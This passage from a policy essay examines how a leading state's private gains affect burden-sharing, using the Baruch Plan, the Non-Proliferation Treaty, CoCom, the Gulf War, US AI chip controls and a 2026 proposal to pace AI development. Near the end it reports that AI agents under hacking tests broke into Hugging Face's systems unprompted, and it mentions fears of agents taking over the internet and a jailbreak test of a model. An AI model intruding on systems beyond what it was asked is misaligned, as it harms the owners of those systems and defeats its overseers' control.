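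Newman and Cain's effect also differs from the suspicion that Bayes' rule produces. The participants already knew the motive, and they disliked the mixture. Evidence that R was dangerous would reassure a government that doubted A's reasons, but it might do little to satisfy a public that objected to A's profit. Governments presumably care less than the participants did about whether an actor is morally admirable, and more about what it will do next.

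### From budgets to a single attack

Governments can adjust defence budgets by a percent or two each year, whereas halting an AI project is closer to a single decision with one large downside. The spill-in coefficients in the NATO results measure small budget adjustments, so they are almost no help in predicting whether the same government would risk a war. No test on annual budgets could show how large a private gain a government would need before it acted.

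Whether decisions are repeated also matters. NATO allies negotiate every year, and players in Reuben and Riedl's experiment could respond to low contributions in the next round. A state that has already destroyed a project cannot undo the attack if others refuse to pay. Export controls are easier to compare with defence spending because a government can tighten or relax them as others respond.

The private outputs in NATO were also mostly harmless to the other allies. British troops in the Falklands, for example, did not make Denmark poorer. An AI lead might make the other partners poorer, so evidence from NATO could understate how much private gain would hinder cooperation on AI.

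Research on individual requests for help is closer to the AI case. Barbara Elias collected 144 US requests to local partners in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The partners free-rode on 45% of them, depending on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. This is good evidence that excludability matters for specific acts as well as for budgets. But these partners depended on the United States for their survival, and an AI enforcer's allies may not depend on it in the same way.

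Fang and Ramsay (2010), in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*, offer a different explanation for the high American share. They argue that the country that proposes a joint action, whatever its size, pays most of the cost because its allies know how much it wants to go ahead. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany were richer than Russia and Austria-Hungary but contributed less to their alliances. During the Cold War, the United States was both the largest member of NATO and the usual initiator, so its high share fits both explanations.

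In their model, an action costs more than it is worth to either of two allies alone but less than it is worth to them together. Suppose it costs 1.4 and is worth 1 to each. If looking for another partner is too expensive for the ally that initiates the action, the other ally can wait until the last round of bargaining and offer to pay 0.4, the least the initiator will accept. The initiator then pays the remaining 1.0 and gains nothing, while the other ally gains 0.6.

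Fang and Ramsay do not include a private gain. If the initiator also receives 0.4 that it need not share, it can break even by acting alone, so the ally can now offer nothing and keep the full benefit of 1. The initiator still ends with zero, because the ally has taken the whole value of the private gain by withdrawing its contribution. In this example, an AI enforcer would have good reason to hide how much its lead was worth, even from a friendly government that did not suspect it of seeking a monopoly.

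## What nuclear and trade controls show

States that led efforts to limit dangerous technology have sometimes kept an advantage for themselves, as in three Cold War arrangements. The 1991 Gulf War was about territory, not technology, but it is a useful contrast because the leading state gained influence while others paid most of the cost.

| Case | Shared benefit | Leader's private gain | Who paid | Who objected | What eased the objection |
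|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No atomic arms race | Only holder of the bomb during the transition | Soviet Union first, United States later | Soviet Union | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Fewer nuclear-armed states | Military freedom and influence over allies | States without the bomb, and the superpowers as enforcers | West Germany, India | Civil nuclear rights and promises, but not for India |
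| CoCom, 1949–94 | Slower Soviet weapons development | Possible help to American firms | Exporters in every member country | Western Europe, Japan | Vetoes, exceptions and shorter lists |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Kuwait's independence and safer oil supplies | Influence in the Gulf | Mainly Gulf states, Japan and Germany | Critics who saw a war for oil | United Nations approval and a limited aim |

### The Baruch Plan

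In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an official American study, proposed that an international authority run the world's uranium mines and most dangerous nuclear plants. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and by the middle of the year it had about nine. The authority would spread the plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants of their own. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this as enforcement through transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

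Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, made it stricter. In his speech of 14 June, he told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council member able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

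Every country stood to gain from avoiding an arms race. But the United States would have had the only bombs throughout the transition, and its scientists would still have known how to build them afterwards. If the system had then collapsed, the United States could have rearmed years before anyone else.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have made its concessions first, by admitting foreign inspectors and halting a bomb programme that Stalin had greatly expanded in August 1945. In return it would have received what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls a "pinky promise" of eventual American disarmament. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General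 Assembly that the Baruch Plan was meant to secure an American monopoly.

Each side had proposed the order that suited it. Suppose a completed agreement was worth 10 to the Soviet Union, but it would lose 20 if it opened up to inspectors and the Americans then kept their bombs. It should have accepted only if it thought the United States was at least 67% likely to follow through. If the two sides had instead divided their obligations into five equal steps and taken turns, the Soviet Union would have lost only 4 if the Americans broke a promise, and a likelihood of 29% would have been enough. Small steps are harder to arrange with bombs, because the last bomb a country gives up matters far more than the first, and because a state can't take back what inspectors have already seen.

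The United States did little to make its promise more believable. It tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after Baruch's speech. In December the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, which ended the American monopoly.

It is hard to know how much the suspicion mattered, because Stalin might have refused any plan with serious inspections, however fair. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons about powerful technologies from the years 1944 to 1951. They find that radical schemes to control a technology that threatens human existence can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government may back a plan because it expects its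 rival to refuse, and so get the credit without giving anything up. They also expect secrecy to play an important part. In 1946 the Americans did not know how far the Soviet project had got, or how much Soviet spies had learned about the American one.

An owner who had to stop an AI project before being compensated would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered in return

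The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. They kept their weapons, while every other member had to promise not to acquire any. Most states still had something to gain from this promise, because a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either.

As well as worrying about its security, West Germany, which had a growing reactor industry, feared that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might learn its firms' designs and pass them to competitors. The treaty did not require inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, so American and British firms would avoid the burden and might also profit from their governments' weapons research. In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger accused the superpowers of nuclear complicity.

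The concessions closely matched these fears. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the same inspections, and Britain followed. Euratom, the European nuclear body that included West Germany, kept its own inspectors, and the IAEA later agreed to work through them. The treaty also confirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States thus gave up the commercial advantage its allies resented while keeping its military advantage.

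West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and completed ratification in May 1975. The next month it agreed to sell Brazil reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, so the treaty had evidently not ruined its nuclear industry. But Washington opposed the sale. Despite the concessions that had made West Germany willing to sign, many West Germans still suspected the US government of acting for Westinghouse, an American reactor maker that had wanted the Brazilian business.

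Concessions alone did not persuade West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) suggests from West Germany's history that a protector may have to threaten an ally with abandonment as well as promise to defend it. The United States and the Soviet Union had also settled the question of NATO nuclear sharing without West Germany. President Johnson wanted a treaty, but the United States was planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the two governments worked out an agreement on nuclear sharing and the treaty between 1964 and 1966, and the fleet was never created.

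India's objection was harder to satisfy. India argued that the treaty discriminated between states that had the bomb and states that did not, and it wanted the nuclear powers to accept limits in the same agreement. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and could keep its weapons, while India would have to promise never to build any. The treaty committed its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but set no deadline. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and fell sharply only as the Cold War ended.

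India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to let India buy civil equipment while keeping its weapons. This eased India's complaint about access, but only by making an exception to the rule.

Most other states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the arms race, so prompt disarmament cannot have been a condition for them. An AI leader might hope that a promise to accept limits later, as vague as the treaty's promise of disarmament, would be enough, but other governments now know how long such a promise can go unfulfilled.

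### Coe and Vaynman's case for collusion

Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, in which other states gave up the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would disarm, or as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that it was both. In its model, most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few would build the bomb anyway, so the United States and the Soviet Union coerce them.

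The superpowers can do this only if there are few holdouts. Suppose stopping each one takes 20 units of resources and the superpowers will commit at most 100 in total. They can stop five countries but not twelve. If peaceful technology and other inducements persuade eight of the twelve to comply, the superpowers can stop the other four. Compensation can therefore help an enforcer by reducing the number of states it has to fight.

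The superpowers also need each other, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither can exploit the other. Suppose stopping an ally's bomb programme is worth 50 to a superpower. It loses 30 by pressing the ally if the rival superpower keeps out, but 70 if the rival offers the ally protection in return for changing sides. The superpower will act only if it trusts its rival not to interfere. Each superpower's enforcement encourages the other's, which the joint-product model represents as upward-sloping reaction paths.

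Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states. Their evidence includes documents from the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They report that the data support their predictions, and conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had not found this effect.

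Their account also explains why the treaty came so late. The superpowers could have pushed for one in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in helping some of its clients develop the bomb. They changed their minds after France and China got nuclear weapons and became less obedient allies. If this is right, the main private gain from enforcement was control over allies.

Several historians and political scientists responded in *Article Review Forum 68*, edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, with an introduction and one review by Maddux and Macdonald (2017). Leopoldo Nuti was not convinced that unruly allies were the explanation. He thought the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States mattered more, because it made any war in Europe far more dangerous for both superpowers. He also thought Moscow's main worry was always West Germany. Elisabeth Roehrlich asked how earlier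 cooperation fitted in, such as the creation of the IAEA in 1957 and the partial test ban of 1963.

In the joint-product model, this disagreement is about how much of the benefit was excludable. Most of the superpowers' gain was private if they wanted obedient allies, but much of the rest of the world shared the benefit if they wanted to avoid being dragged into a nuclear war. The treaty's text and much of the superpowers' behaviour fit both motives. Two governments that each did not want a German bomb would often have acted alike even without colluding.

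In a Soviet document that Nuti cites, a diplomat explained that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India did test in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. Such selectivity is to be expected from an enforcer that chooses which projects to oppose according to its own stake.

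Coe and Vaynman's model has two superpowers, and Macdonald asks what would happen if the United States no longer wanted to enforce the treaty, or if China did not share the Soviet Union's interest in colluding. Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives the United States more of the credit, arguing in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* that the treaty needed American effort to become widespread. On either view, the arrangement now looks weaker because, according to the Quincy Institute, Russia and China obstruct sanctions they used to support.

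### Who loses most when the bomb spreads

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig offers a broader explanation of why some states care so much about proliferation. He starts with power projection, the ability to fight a war on another state's territory. A state with this ability can threaten others and offer them protection. It loses some of that freedom when a weaker country gets nuclear weapons, while a state that could never have invaded that country loses much less.

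George Michael's review of Kroenig's 2010 book, *Exporting the Bomb*, describes what a powerful state loses when another country acquires nuclear weapons. Intervention becomes riskier and threats become less believable. The new nuclear state may start regional disputes that draw the powerful state in, or provoke its neighbours into building their own bombs. Allies also become harder to influence. In remarks published by the Cato Institute, Kroenig points out that a country with its own arsenal depends less on others' promises to defend it.

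To test this, Kroenig (2009), in an article also called *Exporting the Bomb*, collected data on transfers of sensitive nuclear technology, such as weapons designs or plants for making bomb material. He expected states to give less help if they could project power over the recipient or if a superpower could pressure them, and to help the enemies of their enemies. Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* says that, in the data from 1951 to 2000, states vulnerable to superpower pressure gave less help, as did members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Economic motives seemed to matter little.

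France's nuclear help to Israel fits Kroenig's theory well. The two shared an enemy in Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt, which was supporting the rebels France was fighting in Algeria, and France could resist American objections. In 1985 Argentina, which was more exposed to American pressure, dropped a plan to sell Libya a plutonium plant. The Soviet Union's help to China fits less well, because Soviet forces could have fought there. Kroenig argues that Moscow put its rivalry with the United States first, until it came to see a nuclear China as a threat to its interests in Asia.

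Kroenig found that power projection explained the policies of the great powers from 1945 to 2000 significantly better than friendship did, though both theories had some support. The friendship theory holds that states oppose bombs for enemies and tolerate them for friends. Changes within countries also fit the power-projection theory. China once favoured spreading nuclear weapons to poorer countries but came to support non-proliferation as its own power grew. Russia became more willing to help Iran after losing much of its military reach.

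But Russia also needed money after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Michael thinks Kroenig neglects this motive. He cites North Korea's help to Syria and the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which he says was held together by money. A state can have both motives. Sensitive transfers are also rare, and Kroenig concedes that it can be too easy to generalise broadly from so few cases.

If Kroenig is right, powerful states would oppose proliferation even if it put nobody else in danger. Weaker states might benefit from proliferation, since it would protect them from intervention. That gives them a reason to distrust an enforcer's warnings. Yet nearly all of them joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They may have resented the great powers' freedom to intervene but feared a nuclear-armed neighbor more.

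In the same forum, Maddux quotes the historian Francis Gavin, who similarly denies that a wish to provide public goods drove American policy, although he says benefits such as global security "may be welcome by-products". This is close to a definition of joint products. The by-product became less reliable when another private interest conflicted with it. The United States had opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme, but then it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that Washington still objected but would set the matter aside for the time being.

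### CoCom and the charge of commercial advantage

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that fewer countries can get what a nuclear weapons programme needs when suppliers form a cartel, but that competition among great powers makes such a cartel harder to sustain. The longest-running attempt to control ordinary industrial goods in this way was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It had 17 members by the end.

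Every member benefited if Soviet weapons improved more slowly. Each also gave up sales, and Western Europe and Japan generally had more trade with communist countries to lose than the United States. In the early years, Washington could make its allies accept these losses because they needed its aid. A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents granted exceptions rather than enforce it. In 1957, when American aid mattered less, Britain abandoned the stricter controls that applied to trade with China, and others followed.

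Allies complained that the rules favoured American companies. A European firm needed the US government's permission to resell many products containing American parts, and some firms suspected that their applications gave American officials useful information about customers. During the 1970s the United States also used exceptions to the embargo more than any other country, even though it wanted others to observe it.

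The complaint was loudest over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms using American designs. The United States imposed the ban on its own, not through CoCom. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers went on selling while European manufacturers were supposed to stop. Britain and France ordered firms to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the ban in November.

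A later dispute shows how hard it is to separate security from trade. A subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became public in 1987. The violation was serious and gave every NATO navy reason for concern. But the United States was then in a bitter trade dispute with Japan over electronics, and Congress punished Toshiba by barring it from American government contracts. Japanese critics saw the punishment as protectionism, and its timing gave them some support.

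But the evidence that CoCom enriched American firms is weak. Many of those firms thought the controls hurt them, because they had to satisfy stricter national rules than their foreign competitors. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the American economy lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of export controls. The estimate depends heavily on how many sales would have gone ahead without the controls, but it makes the allies' suspicion look exaggerated. Some American companies may still have gained in particular markets.

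CoCom lasted for 45 years partly because its members could limit how much trade they lost. Any member could veto an addition to the lists of controlled goods or request an exception for a particular sale, and members shortened the lists several times, notably in 1954 and 1990. The veto reassured allies that Washington could not write the rules to favor its own companies, but it also made the rules weaker and slower to agree on. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves export decisions to each government. Members have less reason to object to it than they had with CoCom, but it is also less able to stop a sale.

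A coalition that restricted AI chips would face the same choice between strict rules and its members' consent. The Soviet bloc was CoCom's target and had no veto in it, so none of these compromises reduced the bloc's objection.

### The war that others paid for

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in early 1991 an American-led coalition drove it out. Sandler and Hartley estimate that the United States paid $8 billion of the $61 billion cost, or 13%. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait together contributed roughly $33 billion, Japan about $10 billion and Germany between $6 billion and $7 billion.

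The United States gained from the 1991 Gulf War beyond the shared benefits of reversing Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and protecting oil supplies. It became the main military power in the Gulf and kept forces there afterwards. Its allies still paid most of the cost of the war, unlike the ally in the earlier bargaining example, which could pay nothing because the initiator's private gain made it willing to act alone.

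One reason is that the biggest payers also had the most to gain. Kuwait recovered its territory and Saudi Arabia removed an army from its border, which neither could have done alone. It was also uncertain whether the United States would fight. The Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47, so American officials collecting pledges could credibly threaten to do less. Japan and Germany, whose constitutions were widely thought to prevent them from sending troops, depended on American protection elsewhere. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless Japan paid the full cost of keeping them there. The United States could threaten to withdraw its protection to collect payment for the war, whose benefits it could not withhold.

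Critics in many countries said the United States was fighting for oil, but several things weakened that charge. Iraq had plainly invaded a neighbour, so outsiders did not need American intelligence to know there was a threat. The Security Council approved the use of force by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. Soon after Iraq left Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush stopped the war instead of marching on Baghdad. He had practical reasons, including the likely cost of an occupation, but a government set on controlling Iraq would have been less willing to leave.

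The 13% figure makes the United States' bargaining position look slightly better than it was. It covers only the additional cost of the war, not the years of spending that built the army. It also leaves out the nearly 150 Americans who died in combat, while Japan contributed money without putting its soldiers in danger.

### Few cases and uncertain motives

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of private gain from those of the other differences among them. For instance, the Baruch Plan demanded that a distrustful rival disarm first, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty let both superpowers keep their weapons. That difference alone could explain why the plan failed and the treaty did not.

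All four leaders also had something to gain, so the cases cannot show what happens when a leader has no private gain. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a possible comparison. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention allowed no member to keep them. It attracted wide support but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a very large weapons programme. The joint-product model would predict such weak enforcement, since no government had a special reason to pay for it. But biological laboratories are also much harder to inspect than nuclear plants, which might explain the weakness just as well.

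Historians still disagree about why the superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though they can read memos that were secret at the time. Governments judging a state's motives within weeks of an attack on an AI project would have far less evidence.

The cases people study are also a biased sample. An arrangement that lasts for decades leaves treaties, meetings and data, while a proposal that fails in a private conversation may leave a single memo. The arrangements that last are likely to be those in which the leader gained enough to stay interested, but no more than others would tolerate. Studying mostly these cases therefore makes it look easier to meet both conditions than it is.

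Such a sample leaves out cases like China's bomb. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the United States, which made its disapproval clear. Each superpower wanted to stop the programme at some point, but never at the same time, and neither was willing to attack without the other.

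## The AI record: chip controls and the 2026 slowdown proposal

No government has admitted to attacking a rival's AI project to stop it. The closest thing to enforcement so far is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China, which began in October 2022. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that American AI companies also slow down, but only as far as their lead over China allowed.

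### The stated aims of the chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department announced the first controls, which required companies to get a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or much of the equipment for making them. Officials said China used such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. They did not cite the danger that an AI system might escape human control. The benefit they promised was therefore mainly a military one for the United States and its allies, rather than one for every country.

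Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier. He said in a speech that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim gives no point at which to stop tightening the controls, whereas a government worried about particular weapons could, at least in principle, stop once further tightening made no difference to those weapons.

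In April 2023 the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, denied that the United States was using its security measures to gain a competitive economic advantage. That may have been true of the motive, but the controls still hurt Chinese companies, because a chip that can train a military model can also train a commercial one. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had slowed down to stay within the original limits.

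Donald Trump's administration also pursued market share. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, another weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

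The administration treated part of the restraint as something it could trade for money and minerals, so the private gain in this case came from enforcing less. A state that wanted to be the only holder of advanced AI, or one that mainly feared an accident in a Chinese data centre, would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it.

The aim of keeping a lead over China persisted. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the United States was ahead and that its ability to "maintain and extend that lead" would depend on energy, talent and computing power. He thought China lagged meaningfully only in computing power. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump and Amodei disagree about slowing down but agree on the need to prevent China from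 catching up.

Nvidia lost a large market in China, which had provided about $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could no longer sell, and by November 2025 its forecasts assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. Washington was responsible for only part of this. According to NDTV, Beijing has avoided the H200 in order to develop its own chip industry. The US government sacrifices nothing when China refuses to buy, so the later losses are weak evidence of American motives. The earlier losses are also weak evidence of how much the government was willing to give up, because Nvidia's shareholders bore most of them.

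### What allies contributed

The United States could not have enforced the controls alone, because Chinese chipmakers could have bought equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands introduced similar rules that September. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the rules' aims included keeping Dutch technology out of foreign weapons and preserving the country's technological leadership. So the Netherlands also expected a private gain, though a much smaller one than the United States did.

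The measured cost to the Netherlands has been lower than one might expect. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, got about 14% of its revenue from China in 2022 and about 36% in 2024. The export controls covered only its better machines, and Chinese customers stocked up on the others. ASML might have sold more without the controls, and it may lose sales later if Chinese firms learn to make their own machines.

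Both countries also acted under pressure. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable controls. An ally could therefore either write its own rules or have Washington apply American rules to its companies, a choice similar to the one CoCom members faced in the 1950s. China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to buyers in every country. Allies did contribute to enforcement, but it is hard to say how much they would have contributed if Washington had only asked.

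Southeast Asian countries have contributed less. Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres there, and according to NDTV, this loophole is harder to close after Trump alienated many of those governments with tariffs. A country that turned away Chinese customers would lose business and gain no lead in AI, much like state C in the worked example.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, sets out what an American lead in AI would be for. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and cheap enough to win customers around the world.

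Some of the benefits Anthropic expects from a lead would be widely shared. Chinese labs often release models that anyone can download, and users can remove the safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Any country could suffer from an attack that such a model made possible.

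Other benefits would go to the United States and its allies, including better defences against Chinese hackers and a military advantage that might deter aggression. Still others are commercial. In the 2028 scenario Anthropic prefers, American AI is the backbone of the global economy, and Chinese companies do not compete for market share outside a narrow group of autocracies. That would be very profitable for Anthropic, and it is not obvious why safety would require it, since a Chinese company could sell customer-service software in Brazil without endangering anyone.

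Like Amodei, Anthropic argues that the lead helps safety because it allows time for caution. It adds that talks with China on AI safety are most promising when the United States has a large advantage. That argument is unlikely to appeal to Beijing, since China would have to fall further behind before the talks could go well.

Anthropic also accuses Chinese labs of "free-riding", by which it means distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation reduces the excludable share of the benefit from American research because it helps the rival that the United States is trying to hold back close part of the gap.

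The paper recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which would make it harder for China to erode the American lead. It also recommends government support for exports of American AI, which would turn that lead into sales. One gap Anthropic points out in the current controls is that US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper.

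### Amodei's proposal of September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

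He did not propose a halt. Companies would go on training models, but slowly enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He set out three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
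- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

As Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, Amodei acknowledges that the size of democracies' AI lead limits how far they can slow down. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes another passage, in which he says a key part of the plan is "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". The wording in both passages is close to Sullivan's in 2022.

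Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted action against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, theft of models and unauthorised distillation. Yet he accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei considered the full pause unlikely.

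The same article criticises the essay for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies a model of a two-sided race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the article, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. If so, Amodei focuses too much on chips and too little on persuading Beijing of the danger. But he is partly trying to ensure that a sprint would fail, and a chip shortage could do that even if China still wanted to try.

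Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal within two days. Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" (full statement in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Trump opposed it, saying on Sunday 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson also ruled out a moratorium because of Chinese competition. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that Trump was right.

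### How China replied

Chinese critics concluded the opposite, that the proposal was a way to hold China back. Some spoke for the government, while others wrote in state-controlled newspapers, which tend to be blunter than officials and do not commit Beijing to anything.

| Source | Status | Responding to | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Official | Amodei's essay | Fearmongering and confrontation disrupt AI governance |
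| Commerce Ministry | Official | A US advisory on distillation | The US wants a "monopoly of the AI industry" |
| Global Times | State-run newspaper | Amodei's essay | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" |
| China Daily | State-owned newspaper | Amodei, Altman and Musk | A "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance |

China's Commerce Ministry made the charge closest to monopoly-seeking, but it was not about the slowdown. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, shows that the ministry was answering the FBI and two other American agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry also called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The Associated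 Press report does not include that remark, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

The Foreign Ministry's answer was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI, and he did not use the word "monopoly". A senior security official was more pointed. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

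Commentators have sometimes mistaken newspaper editorials for the views of China's leaders. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but the Associated Press attributes it to the Global Times. The Global Times also accused Amodei of trying to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance. China Daily complained that the companies were drafting the membership rules of a club before announcing the guest list (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*).

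These complaints have some basis in the essay. Amodei asks companies in democracies to agree on limits first and brings in China only at the third step, while the chip controls apply from the start. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the scholars the Global Times consulted, also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The danger Amodei described could still be real.

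On 14 September, the day of the Foreign Ministry's reply, China released an updated AI safety framework that describes part of the same danger. A national standards body wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, so it carries more weight as official policy than any editorial. It warns that AI shows a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which Amodei gave as his first reason for slowing down, and that it may develop faster than people can anticipate or control. Chinese officials could therefore both suspect Amodei's motives and share his fear, just as the observers in the earlier calculation became more suspicious of state A and more worried about project R.

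### How large the American lead is

If the United States is to slow down only as far as its lead allows, the size of that lead matters a great deal, and recent estimates put it at around half a year. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, finds that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said six to nine, while Anthropic's May paper says "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. These estimates probably all draw on many of the same public test results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

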